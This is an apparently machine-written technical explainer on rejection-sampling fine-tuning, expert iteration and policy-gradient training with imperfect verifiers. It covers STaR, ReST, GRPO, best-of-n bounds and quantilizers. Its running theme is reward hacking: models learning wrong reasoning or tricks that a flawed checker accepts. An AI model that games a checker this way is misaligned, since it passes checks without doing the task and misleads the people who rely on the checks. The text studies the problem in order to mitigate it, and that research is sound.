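# Rejection-Sampling and Expert-Iteration Fine-Tuning with Imperfect Verifiers

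## How a model is trained on its own graded samples

Developers can train a language model on its own answers. They give it a set of problems, have it answer each one several times, run a checker over the answers, and train the model to imitate those that passed. Names for this kind of method include rejection-sampling fine-tuning, self-training and expert iteration. The main alternative is policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which treats the same checker's verdict as a score and adjusts the model to increase that score.

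Both approaches inherit the checker's mistakes. A program that compares only final answers passes a solution with nonsensical reasoning and a correct final answer, and a short list of software tests passes code that works only on the tested cases. With enough training, a model may produce more and more of these wrongly accepted outputs. Researchers call the result reward hacking. The score rises while performance on the intended task falls, or the model bypasses the task altogether. Does imitating what a flawed checker accepts exploit its flaws less than optimizing its score directly?

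In a single round of imitation, all the training data come from the starting model, so a trick that this model never uses cannot enter the data. But once a wrong answer passes the checker, imitation gives it the same weight as a right one.

### The common loop

The policy is the model being trained. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses, and sampling means drawing responses from that distribution. The verifier grades responses. It can be a program that compares the final answer with a known one, a set of unit tests, a reward model (a second network that predicts human ratings), or another language model acting as judge. The training loop uses the policy and the verifier in five steps.

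1. Draw one or more responses to each prompt from the policy. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are; at the lowest setting, greedy decoding, the model always writes its most likely next word.
2. Grade every response with the verifier.
3. Keep the responses that the verifier accepted, or those with the highest scores, and discard the rest. Many versions also remove duplicates or limit how many responses one prompt may contribute.
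4. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses, exactly as if a human expert had written them.
5. Stop, or return to the first step and sample from the new policy.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is supervised training on a model's own accepted samples. Expert iteration repeats this process in rounds, each time sampling from the latest policy.

The term "rejection" comes from rejection sampling, a statistical method for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample. The method draws from an easier distribution and accepts each draw with a probability proportional to how likely it is under the hard distribution relative to the easier one. Here the hard distribution is the policy's own reasoning, restricted to reasoning that ends in the right answer. As *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) explains, the acceptance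 probability then equals the chance that a given chain of reasoning leads to that answer. A finished chain nearly always determines the answer, so this chance is close to zero or one, and the procedure reduces to keeping every response with the right answer. The paper also shows that when the policy almost always fails a prompt, developers must draw many samples to get a usable one.

### What the verifier can get wrong

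Suppose a word problem asks how many square metres of turf will cover a garden 3 metres wide and 6 metres long. The answer is 18. The policy writes four responses, and the verifier checks whether the numeral 18 appears on the last line of each.

| Response | Verdict | Intended task |
|---|---|---|
| A: multiplies 3 by 6 and writes 18 | accepts | correct |
| B: adds the four sides, 3 + 6 + 3 + 6, and writes 18 | accepts | wrong method |
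| C: multiplies 3 by 6 and writes "eighteen" | rejects | correct |
| D: adds 3 and 6 and writes 9 | rejects | wrong |

Response B is an accepted error, or false positive. It passes the verifier even though it computes the perimeter instead of the required area, because the two numbers happen to be equal for this garden. A model that learns B's method will calculate 18 square metres of turf for a garden of 4 by 5 metres, which needs 20. Response C is a false negative, a correct response that the verifier rejects.

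Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here one half. The error share is the remaining share, the accepted errors. The false-positive rate is instead the share of all wrong responses that pass. Precision depends on this rate and also on how often the policy is right. For example, a verifier might pass every correct response and one wrong response in ten. On an easy prompt, where 90 of 100 responses are correct, it accepts 90 correct responses and 1 wrong one, for a precision of 99%. On a hard prompt, where only 10 of 100 are correct, the same verifier accepts 10 correct responses and 9 wrong ones, for a precision of 53%.

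Precision can fall much lower than that in practice. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write complete video-game projects and compared two automatic checks. The lenient check opened each project without treating code errors as fatal, and it accepted 887 of 888 candidates. Only 73 of those also launched cleanly under the stricter check, so the lenient check had a precision of about 8% by the stricter standard.

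Verifier mistakes also differ in whether they recur. A language model acting as judge may pass response B on one reading and fail it on the next. This error is random, and over many gradings B still scores lower than A. The answer matcher in the garden example makes a systematic error, because it passes B every time. Regrading or resampling cannot separate B from A, since the verifier gives both the same score. Results about random error therefore may not apply to systematic error. Zhou and colleagues make this point about work by Plesner and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning tolerated up to 15% wrong labels. That experiment drew new errors on each pass through the data, and Plesner and colleagues called for a study with fixed errors.

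### From game search to language models

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration by training a neural network to play Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. The network, called the apprentice, picks moves quickly. The expert is a slower tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations before choosing a move, using the apprentice's predictions to decide which lines to explore. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, the expert analyses them, and a new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices. The improved apprentice then guides the search in the next round, which makes the search stronger. The basic version discards the old data and trains a new network from scratch each round. An "online" version, which pools the data from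 all rounds, learned faster. Both versions learned stronger play than REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient method. The final search program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when each ran 10,000 search iterations per move.

Language-model versions of expert iteration keep the alternation but drop the tree search. The "expert" is the current policy, sampled many times, plus a filter. In Hex, the expert's advantage over the policy comes from looking ahead, and the rules determine who won each simulated game. Any advantage a filtered language model has over the unfiltered one comes from the verifier's verdicts, so the next policy also learns whatever the verifier mistakes for quality.

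In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) sampled 96 solutions to each school mathematics problem, removed incorrect solutions and duplicates, fine-tuned the original pretrained language model on the rest, and repeated the process until accuracy on held-out problems stopped rising. This took two rounds when the first samples came from a model with prior supervised training, and four when they came from the pretrained model.

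### STaR and rationalization

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) brought the loop to step-by-step reasoning with *STaR*, the self-taught reasoner. They started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a handful of worked examples. The model wrote a rationale (a short chain of reasoning) and an answer for each problem. If the answer matched the known one, they added the rationale to the training set. They then fine-tuned the original model, not the latest one, on this set, used the result to write the next batch of rationales, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. Decoding was greedy, so each problem could supply at most one rationale per round.

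A loop like this stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because failed attempts supply no training data. Zelikman and colleagues added a step called rationalization. For each problem the model got wrong, they put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and asked for a rationale that leads to it. If the model then reached the answer, they deleted the hint and added the rationale to the training set as though the model had found it unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the share of training problems with a usable rationale rose from 70% to 87%, and accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.5%. On grade-school word problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

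Rationalization also makes it easier for a model to produce incorrect reasoning that the verifier accepts. A model given the answer 18 can write almost any reasoning before it, and the answer matcher will accept the solution. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried rationalization and saw a substantial increase in solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. They left it out of their method.

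STaR had the same problem even without hints. A guess on a five-way multiple-choice question is right about 20% of the time, whatever the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that some rationales with correct answers merely asserted that the chosen option had the property the question asked about. They also tried sampling at higher temperatures instead of using rationalization, but reported that this produced more right answers from wrong reasoning and that the written working in the arithmetic task gradually became meaningless. Later papers nonetheless report gains when sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. Stronger starting models probably explain part of this, since a model that usually reasons well gets fewer of its right answers by luck.

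### One round, many samples

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, named rejection-sampling fine-tuning and described its simplest form, a single round. They fine-tuned a model on human-written solutions to grade-school math problems, then sampled 100 solutions per problem from it at temperature 0.7. They selected solutions that had the right final answer and whose calculations were all confirmed by a Python program, then kept one for each distinct list of equations. They added these to the human-written data and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the combined set. LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, produced about 53 correct solutions per problem, of which about 5 were distinct, and its test accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 89 correct solutions per problem but fewer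 than 3 distinct ones, and it did not improve.

Removing duplicates increases variety, which seemed to help, but it can also increase the share of wrong solutions. Response B in the garden example adds up the sides, and it passes the calculation check because 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 is 18. If 95 of 100 accepted solutions compute 3 × 6 or 6 × 3 and the other five add up the sides, keeping one solution per equation list leaves three solutions, one of them wrong, because the rule counts a different order of numbers as a different equation. The share of wrong solutions rises from 5% to 33%, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but their accuracy figures suggest that the benefit of variety outweighed the harm on these problems.

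### ReST, ReST-EM and best-of-n filtering

A learned reward model returns a score on a scale instead of a pass or fail, so someone has to choose a threshold for the outputs used in training. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that alternates a Grow step with several Improve steps. The Grow step samples a large batch of outputs from the current policy and adds them to the original human data. Each Improve step fine-tunes the latest policy on outputs that score above a threshold, which rises from one step to the next, for instance from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. ReST does not limit how many outputs it keeps per prompt.

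In the same paper, Gulcehre and colleagues make an early version of the claim that imitation is safer. They describe methods that learn from a fixed batch of samples as "less prone to reward hacking" and compare ReST with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on German-to-English translation. With a similar amount of training data, ReST reached a higher reward-model score, 77.8 to PPO's 71.6. PPO's score on BLEU, a separate measure of overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. The result favours imitation, but it comes from one PPO set-up and one language pair. ReST also kept human translations in its training mix, which by itself would keep the policy close to ordinary translation. Nor was ReST immune to reward hacking. A second Grow step raised its reward-model score further, but human raters gave the best marks to versions with only one.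 Gulcehre and colleagues warn that the risk of overfitting to the reward model increases with each repetition.

ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, simplifies ReST for tasks with a pass-or-fail verifier. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating a target distribution and fitting a model to it. In ReST-EM, the target is the previous policy reweighted by the reward, which is the previous policy restricted to accepted responses when the reward is one or zero. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, kept at most 10 accepted solutions for each, and fine-tuned the base model afresh in every round. Restarting from the base model gave similar results on the original task to continuing from the previous round's model, but much better results on a second programming test. In mathematics,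 three rounds reached 41.9%, while one round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. In programming, a second round made results worse, which Singh and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small set of problems.

Restarting from the base model limits drift, but it does not remove the effects of the verifier's mistakes. The latest policy generates each round's data, so a behavior that the verifier wrongly rewards in round one can carry over to the next model through the round-two samples.

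The cap of 10 keeps easy prompts, which yield the most accepted samples, from dominating the training set. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) ran RFT uncapped on 100 counting problems. About a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted samples. However, precision tends to be lowest on hard prompts, so a cap can also raise the share of wrong responses in the training set if the verifier's false-positive rate is about the same on easy and hard prompts. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard prompt, 10 of the 110 accepted responses were wrong, or 9%. Keeping a random 10 from each prompt raises the expected share to 24%.

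Best-of-n, the simplest selection rule, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. When it is used to choose a model's answer to a question, the model's weights don't change. Dong and colleagues (2023) used it to filter training data and called the method reward-ranked fine-tuning, or RAFT. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes RAFT as a loop that samples n responses per prompt, keeps those with the highest reward, and fine-tunes the current policy on them. When the verifier only passes or fails responses, all accepted responses have the same top score, so best-of-n filtering keeps all of them. Fine-tuning builds some of the benefit of selection into the model. The best ReST model of Gulcehre and colleagues needed fewer than 10 draws per sentence to match the reward that their supervised model reached with 200.

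| Method | Repeats sampling? | Each round trains from | Accepted samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration in Hex | yes | a new network | one search result per board position |
| STaR | yes | the original pretrained model | at most one |
| RFT | no | the pretrained model | one per distinct list of equations |
| ReST | yes | the previous policy | all above a rising threshold |
| ReST-EM | yes | the base model | at most 10 |
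| RAFT | yes | the current policy | the highest-scoring, including ties |
| Expert iteration on school mathematics | yes | the pretrained model | all distinct correct solutions |

Developers and researchers still use these methods, which date from 2017 to 2024. Zhou and colleagues used much the same loop in their 2026 game-writing experiment. They sampled eight candidates per prompt, filtered them with a launch test, and trained a fresh adapter (a small set of extra weights) on the original base model in every round.

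### The supervised loss and the policy-gradient updates

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_i$ for the $i$-th response to it, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ assigns to that response. All the imitation methods minimize some version of

$$L_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i \text{ accepted}} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Each training step raises the log-probability of every accepted response with equal weight. Rejected responses do not appear in the training objective, so they lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one.

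REINFORCE works from the reward $r_i$ that the verifier gives each response and follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(r_i - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right],$$

where $b$ is a baseline, typically an average reward. A response that scores above the baseline becomes more likely and one that scores below it becomes less likely. Xiong and colleagues use no baseline but set the reward to +1 for accepted responses and −1 for rejected ones, which has a similar effect; they describe it as fine-tuning on the positive samples and "unlearning" the negative ones. If the reward is 1 or 0 and there is no baseline, rejected samples drop out. Zelikman and colleagues used this fact to present STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient, though the two can agree or diverge depending on the baseline and on how long training continues on old samples.

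GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of $n$ responses to the same prompt and computes for each an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. The advantage measures how many standard deviations the response's reward lies above or below the group average. The policy then maximizes

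$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\right].$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio further once it has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from one in the favoured direction. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and set $\beta$ to 0.04. Chaudhry used 8 and set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty.

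Apart from clipping and the KL penalty, each of these updates multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by a different weight. The weights for the four garden responses are as follows.

| | A (correct, accepted) | B (wrong, accepted) | C (correct, rejected) | D (wrong, rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of ±1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| GRPO | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

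Every method reinforces the accepted error B as strongly as the correct response A. The methods differ in how they treat the rejected responses, C and D. Imitation methods such as RFT ignore both, so a false negative removes one training example. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO suppress both equally, which is useful for the incorrect D but trains the model against the correct C.

GRPO's weights also depend on the difficulty of the prompt. If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. So if a policy already answers every garden problem by adding up the sides, and passes every time, GRPO stops reinforcing those answers, while RFT would keep training on all of them. If only one response in a group of eight passes, its GRPO weight is about 2.6; if seven pass, each gets about 0.4. GRPO therefore gives the most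 weight per accepted response to rare successes on hard prompts. At a constant false-positive rate, those successes are the most likely to be wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

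## What theory says about one round of selection and imitation

A general formula lies behind the earlier example in which one verifier was far less precise on a hard prompt than on an easy one. Let $a$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt, the share of its responses that are correct. Let $t$ be the verifier's true-positive rate, the share of correct responses that pass, and let $f$ be its false-positive rate. Of all the responses to this prompt, a share $ta$ is correct and accepted and a share $f(1-a)$ is wrong and accepted. Bayes' rule then gives

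$$\text{precision} = \frac{ta}{ta + f(1-a)},$$

and the error share is one minus this. For a verifier that passes 95% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, the formula gives the following results.

| Success rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 19% | 4% | 83% |
| 5% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 4.95% | 16% |

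Errors are therefore concentrated on hard prompts. Suppose a training set has one prompt with a success rate of 50% and another with 5%, and the developer samples the same number of responses to each. The hard prompt supplies 16% of the accepted responses but about two thirds of the accepted errors.

Equivalently, filtering with the verifier multiplies the odds that a response is correct by $t/f$, which is 19 here. Raising $t$ from 95% to 100% would increase those odds by only about 5%, while cutting $f$ from 5% to 1% would multiply them by five. A stricter verifier can therefore improve precision even if it rejects more correct responses. For example, if stricter checks cut $f$ to 1% but also rejected half of the correct responses that used to pass, precision on the hard prompt would rise from 50% to 71%.

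If fine-tuning makes the policy reproduce the accepted responses exactly, its accuracy on each prompt equals the precision, which is higher than the old success rate whenever $t > f$. On the hard prompt, accuracy rises from 5% to 50%. But accepted errors also rise, from 4.75% of all responses to 50%, because the verifier misses all of the policy's remaining mistakes.

### Larger sampling budgets

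In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to argue against drawing many samples per prompt. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one accepted and one rejected, and they assume that the verifier passes every correct response ($t = 1$). The number of draws $n$ does not appear in the formula, so sampling a prompt more often does not change the precision for that prompt, but it can change which prompts enter the training set. A prompt whose first accepted response comes on the sixteenth attempt enters only if $n$ is at least 16. Such a late acceptance suggests that the policy is weak on that prompt, which makes the accepted response more likely to be wrong.

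Rao and colleagues prove that the expected error share on these late-entering prompts rises with $n$. The proof assumes that all success rates are equally likely beforehand and that $f$ is the same for every prompt. Working out the integral in their proof gives a simple expression for the expected error share:

$$\frac{nf}{1+nf}.$$

When $f$ is 5%, this is 9% for prompts that first succeed at $n = 2$, 29% at $n = 8$ and 44% at $n = 16$, and it approaches 100% as $n$ grows.

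Rao and colleagues had human experts check a sample of accepted responses, and the share judged wrong rose with the number of attempts, as predicted. It was 28% for prompts that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. With $f$ set to 16%, the expression gives 24%, 36% and 51% for the middle of each range, which is close for a model with one adjustable number. Language models acting as judges missed many of these errors, and the better of the two flagged 12%, 18% and 24% in the same three groups.

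A larger budget can also raise the error share of the whole training set, depending on how many responses the developer keeps per prompt. If the developer keeps every accepted response, the expected numbers of right and wrong responses both grow in proportion to $n$, so the error share stays the same. If the developer keeps one per prompt, as in DPO, hard prompts gain weight as $n$ grows, much as they do under ReST-EM's cap. For the two prompts with success rates of 50% and 5%, the error share then rises from about 12% with one draw per prompt to about 25% with 16.

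The training results of Rao and colleagues give only mixed support for small budgets. Going from 2 to 16 draws lowered the average mathematics score of Llama-3.1-8B from 21.7% to 20.7% but raised that of Qwen3-4B from 56.7% to 57.8%. When they fixed the training set at 5,000 pairs, Llama scored 21.3% or 21.4% at every budget. When they replaced a fifth of the reference answers with "0", 16 draws produced a response matching the false answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% for two draws. Yet after four rounds, the model trained with 16 draws scored 19.1% and the one trained with two scored 12.7%, so the extra correct data outweighed the extra errors in this test. Rao and colleagues attribute the two-draw model's lower score to too little usable data.

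### How far selection can raise a response's probability

Precision describes the accepted responses as a group. Other theoretical results bound how much selection can amplify a particular response, such as one that fools the verifier. Suppose the policy writes that response with probability $e$. Best-of-n can select it only if it appears among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability $1-(1-e)^n \le ne$. The same bound holds for a category of responses, such as all programs that merely recognize the test cases, if $e$ is their combined probability.

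*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-n selects a given response when no two responses have the same score. It is $F^n - (F-e)^n$, where $e$ is the chance of drawing that response in a single sample and $F$ is the chance that a random draw scores no higher than it. For a trick that outscores everything else, $F$ is one, and best-of-16 has the following effect.

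| Probability of the trick before selection | Probability after best-of-16 | Cap, $ne$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.0016% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | none (above 100%) |

Researchers more often summarize the effect of selection by its KL divergence from the original policy. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. For best-of-n, many papers give it as

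$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 1.84 nats at $n = 16$ (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is an upper bound and that the true value can be much lower. It is exact only in the limit where every single response has a negligible probability and no two have the same score. If the most likely response has probability $\delta$, the expression is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. At $n = 16$ the excess is therefore below 0.01 nats if no response is more likely than about 1 in 48,000. Long essays may well meet that condition, but short answers do not. If a policy answers yes or no with equal probability and the verifier prefers yes, the divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, however large $n$ becomes.

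A limit on KL divergence protects much less against a rare trick than the cap of $ne$ does. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay low even when one response becomes vastly more likely. At a divergence of 1.84 nats from the starting policy, a trick's probability could rise from 0.1% to 36%, whereas best-of-16 can raise it to at most 1.6%. Two training methods with the same KL divergence may therefore amplify a rare trick by very different amounts.

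A pass-or-fail filter has a different cap. The verifier accepts a share $p = ta + f(1-a)$ of responses, and each accepted response becomes exactly $1/p$ times as likely, whether it is right or wrong. Beirami and colleagues obtain the same factor for a procedure that resamples until a score reaches a threshold, and they show that its KL divergence is exactly $\log(1/p)$. With the 95%-and-5% verifier, the factor is 2 on the prompt with a 50% success rate and 10.5 on the prompt with a 5% rate. The developer chooses $n$ but not $p$. The cap is highest on prompts that the policy mostly fails, where precision is also lowest. If the developer repeats the loop, the factors from successive rounds multiply.

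### Quantilizers

Quantilizers, an older proposal for safer agents, rely on the same kind of cap. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, introduced them in a 2016 workshop paper. They address the problem that a designer's score may omit things the designer cares about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

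A maximizer takes the action with the highest score. A $q$-quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those of human demonstrators, and samples at random from the top share $q$ of that distribution as ranked by score. A 0.1-quantilizer, for instance, picks a random action from the best-scoring 10%. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. So if $c(y)$ is any harm that the score leaves out, with $c(y) \geq 0$, then

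$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(y)] \leq \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(y)].$$

Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 does 1,000 units of damage, an average of 0.1 units per action. A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 1 unit of damage on average. If the damaging action has the highest score, a maximizer causes 1,000 units every time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that quantilizers give the best worst-case guarantee under two conditions. The base distribution must do little unmeasured harm on average, and there must be a limit to how far an action's true value can exceed its score. A strategy that always takes one action has no comparable protection, because that action might be the one that causes all the harm.

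A pass-or-fail filter is a quantilizer with $q = p$, because the accepted responses are the top share $p$ and all have the same score. If each accepted error counts as one unit of harm and everything else counts as zero, the base policy's average harm is $f(1-a)$. The quantilizer bound is then $f(1-a)/p$, which equals the share of errors among accepted responses given by Bayes' rule.

The argument that selection is safer than maximizing is that filtering keeps accepted responses in the same proportions as before. If the policy wrote 99 correct solutions for every accepted error, the training data will have the same ratio. A maximizer gets full reward for either kind, so it could produce only accepted errors without losing any score.

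The guarantee covers scores that are too high. Carey shows that it fails when actions can be arbitrarily better than their scores as well as arbitrarily worse. Only plain imitation of the base distribution then has a guarantee. When the possible loss is limited but the possible gain is not, either plain imitation or maximizing the score has the best guarantee. With a verifier, the underrated responses are the false negatives, and filtering removes all of them. This does harm if the verifier tends to reject unusual but valuable solutions.

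### Common errors and generalization

The caps protect against errors that the starting policy almost never makes, but do very little against common ones. Without exceeding its cap, a trick that appears in one response in ten can make up more than 81% of best-of-16 selections. On the hard prompt discussed earlier, accepted errors made up less than 5% of the responses before filtering and half of those that remained, which is also within the relevant cap.

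Even a rare error can enter the data many times in a large training run. If a developer draws 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, a trick with a probability of one in a thousand will appear about 160 times. At an acceptance rate of 9.5%, those 160 responses would make up about 1% of the accepted data. The cap correctly implies that they stay a small minority, but it does not establish whether 160 examples are enough to teach the model the trick.

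The caps also describe the selected data, and they apply to the trained model only if it reproduces those data without generalizing from them, but neural networks do generalize. In the garden example, the verifier accepts adding up the sides for the 3-by-6 garden but would reject it for the 4-by-5 one, so the method never enters the data for the second prompt. A model trained on the first prompt may still use the method on the second. The second prompt's cap doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each prompt's responses depend only on that prompt's own data. This seems to be the weakest point in the case for selection, since developers fine-tune models so that they will generalize.

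Carey also notes that the guarantee applies to an ideal quantilizer, which a trained network only approximates from a finite sample. He tested such networks on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In a two-hilled driving task, the score rewarded being far to the right instead of reaching the finish. In another task, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward instead of moving forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey ranked human demonstrations by the flawed score and trained networks to imitate the highest-scoring ones, which is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning except that the demonstrations came from people.

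Reinforcement-learning agents trained on the same scores exploited them in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the intended goal each time. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, a quantilizer that copied only the top 1% did clearly better on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including Pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiment supports the claim that selecting is safer than maximizing, though the quantilizers had human play to copy while the other agents were trained to maximize the flawed score. It gives much less reason to think that selecting by a flawed score is better than imitating all the demonstrations.

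### Softer selection

If strong selection finds a verifier's flaws, a developer can select more weakly. The simplest way is to reduce $n$, and soft best-of-n offers finer control. It draws $n$ responses as usual and then picks response $i$ at random with probability

$$\frac{\exp(\lambda r_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\lambda r_j)},$$

where $r_i$ is the response's score. At $\lambda = 0$ the scores have no effect and the result is the original policy. As $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

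*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact expression for the resulting policy. It implies that, for scores between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than $n\exp(\lambda)/(\exp(\lambda)+n-1)$ times as likely. With $n = 16$ and $\lambda = 2$ the limit is 5.3, compared with 16 for best-of-n. The paper also proves upper bounds on the method's KL divergence and on its regret, which is how far its expected true reward falls short of the best possible. The regret analysis assumes that rewards and the proxy's error are bounded. In some cases the regret bound is smaller than the one for best-of-n, though a smaller upper bound does not guarantee smaller regret in any particular case. The paper's theory and experiments both indicate that softening helps most when the proxy reward is poor.

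Best-of-Poisson makes the number of draws random. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, draw a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, add one so that there is always at least one response, and then apply best-of-n with that many draws. A single setting, $\mu$, controls the strength of selection. If $u$ is a response's percentile rank under the proxy reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, selection multiplies its probability by

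$$(\mu u + 1)\exp(\mu(u-1)).$$

The factor is largest for the top-ranked response, where it equals $\mu + 1$, the average number of draws. So the cap on how much a rare trick's probability can grow is the same as for best-of-n with that many draws.

The stated guarantee for Best-of-Poisson is that, when the scores are percentile ranks, its KL divergence from the original policy is less than 0.007 nats above the minimum possible for the same expected proxy reward. This does not make the true reward any higher. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at the policy that attains this minimum, so if both methods used the same percentile scores and reached their ideal result, they would produce almost the same distribution. Any difference in safety would have to come from how strongly developers optimize with each method or from how real training departs from the ideal.

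Both methods still require a choice of selection strength, which Khalaf and colleagues call hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which true reward stops rising. For soft best-of-n, this is the value of $\lambda$ at which a higher proxy reward no longer goes with a higher true reward among the selected responses. In a test where the proxy was misleading only for the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n at around 50 draws and above. The algorithm needs a set of responses with known true rewards, for example from a more expensive judge, and errors in those labels can lead to a poor setting.

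HedgeTune also relies on true reward having at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. This does not hold for every bounded true reward, although Khalaf and colleagues state it as a theorem. Suppose that the only correct responses are those in the bottom third of the proxy ranking and those between the 97th and 99.9th percentiles. The chance that best-of-n selects a correct response then falls from 36% at $n = 1$ to 14% at $n = 5$, rises to 86% at $n = 100$, and falls below 1% at $n = 5{,}000$. There is at most one turning point if true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking, as when quality rises with the proxy score and then falls among the highest-scoring responses. Measured best-of-n curves often rise and then fall in this way.

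Softening the selection helps less with a pass-or-fail verifier. All accepted responses have the same score, so the ratio of correct to wrong among them is the same at any setting, and weaker selection only adds back rejected responses. On the earlier hard prompt, where the success rate is 5% and filtering raises accuracy to 50%, soft best-of-n with $\lambda = 2$ and many draws would cut accepted errors from 50% of the output to 22%. But accuracy would also fall to 22%, and most of the output would be wrong answers that the verifier had rejected. This trade makes sense only if an error that passes the verifier does much more damage than one that fails.

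## What theory says about repeated rounds and policy gradients

For a small enough update on fresh samples, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and the policy gradient move the model in the same direction on any single prompt. Let $p$ again be the share of responses that the verifier accepts. The average RFT gradient over the accepted responses is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \mid y \text{ accepted}\right] = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y \text{ accepted}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{p}\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

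The last step holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm equals the gradient of the probability. REINFORCE follows $\nabla_\theta\, p$ when the reward is 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the rest, so the first RFT step is a policy-gradient step multiplied by $1/p$. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses this identity to explain why RFT does well early in training. The identity also means that the first RFT step offers no more protection against accepted errors than a policy-gradient step does.

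The factor $1/p$ matters when training covers many prompts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that each method performs gradient ascent on a different increasing function of $p$. For REINFORCE, the function is $p$ itself. For RFT, it is $\log p$ if each prompt's accepted responses share a fixed total weight. For GRPO with large groups and no clipping or KL penalty, it is $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of each function gives the weight that the method puts on a prompt.

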